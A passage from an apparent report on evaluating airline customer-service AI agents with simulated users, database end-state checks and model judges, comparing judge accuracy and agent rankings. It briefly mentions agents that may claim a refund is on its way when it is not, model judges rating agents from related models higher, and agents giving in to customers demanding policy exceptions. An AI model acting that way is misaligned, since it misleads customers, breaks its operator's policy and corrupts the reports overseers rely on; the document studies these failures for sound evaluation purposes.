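Both are partly right. A customer can't see the database, so they will probably believe an agent that says the refund is on its way, whether or not it is. Of the deliberately weakened agents, the one with the highest human rating had been cut off in the middle of a task. But the two audits found flawed keys often enough that the check must also have marked some successes as failures. To find out how many, someone with the policy, the full conversation and the final database would have to regrade the disputed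 cases.

### Model judges

Many companies use a language model as the judge because it can assess things that no database records, such as whether the agent explained the policy honestly. How well this works depends a lot on what the judge can see. Bodhwani and colleagues gave one model judge only the conversation, and another the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls as well:

| Judge | Failure rate among conversations it approved | Failure rate among all conversations |
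|---|---|---|
| Three people, conversation only | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| Model, conversation only | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| Model, with goal and tool calls | 20.0% | 40.2% |

Even the best-informed judge was wrong in one of every five approvals, according to the end-state check. So an airline couldn't treat the judge's approval as proof that a refund was right.

Judges also give higher ratings to agents built on related models. Claude Opus 4.8 rated agents built on Claude models higher relative to other agents than GPT-5.5 did, by about 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. An airline can reduce this risk by choosing a judge made by a different company from the one that made its agent's model. Adding more judges didn't help much. When choosing between similar agents, the average of four judges had the same error rate as the best single judge, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes.

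Model judges are good enough to pick out conversations for people to review. Kirgis and colleagues used them to flag suspect tasks, then checked each one by hand. The airline could do the same with conversations about refunds, and have staff grade a random sample of those the judge approved to estimate how many errors it misses.

### Rankings and faults when the rates are wrong

Defenders of simulation can accept most of these criticisms, because a simulation that adds ten points to every agent's success rate still ranks the agents correctly. Zhou, Sun and colleagues take roughly this position, and recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

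The ranking of agents can change if simulation overstates the performance of some more than others. For example, an agent that asks good questions when a customer is vague may look no better than one that guesses if the simulated customer volunteers everything. Kirgis and colleagues found a similar case among 13 tasks in which the customer keeps demanding an exception to the policy. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the two had about the same pass^5.

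Bodhwani and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence on rankings. They tested 25 agents, built from 14 models at different temperatures, and the best-informed judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking from the end-state check. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 points, the judge ranked the worse one higher in 27 of 87 pairs (31%, compared with 50% for guessing). Companies usually have to choose between agents that close. The 0.94 correlation is also between two graders of the same simulated conversations, so it is little evidence of how the agents would rank with real customers.

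Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked nine agents by users' satisfaction in about 1,000 real sessions each, then ranked them again with each simulated user. The best simulated user for this purpose put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as real users did, while the one with the highest overall score matched only 26. Guessing would match about 18. The same model labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so its errors may have made the rankings agree more than they should. Satisfaction is also an imperfect standard. The study is still fair evidence that simulation can separate good agents from bad ones, but it gives little support for using simulation to choose between two good ones.

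The case for using simulation to find faults is stronger, because it doesn't depend on how often the faults occur. If an agent pays a refund twice after a simulated timeout, the developer has a bug to fix, however rare timeouts are. But simulated users who make only polite, complete requests won't expose faults that appear only when a customer is terse or confused. An airline could measure how many faults its simulation catches by listing every fault that staff find in the first month of real use and counting how many the simulation had already revealed.

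To test the simulation's rankings, the airline could randomly assign real customers to two agents that scored almost the same in simulation, with staff approving payments. If the agents' true success rates are 90% and 92%, the airline would need about 3,200 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At 1,000 requests a day that takes less than a week, but somebody has to grade all 6,400 conversations correctly. To learn how often the simulation picks the better agent, the airline would have to repeat the test with other pairs over several releases.
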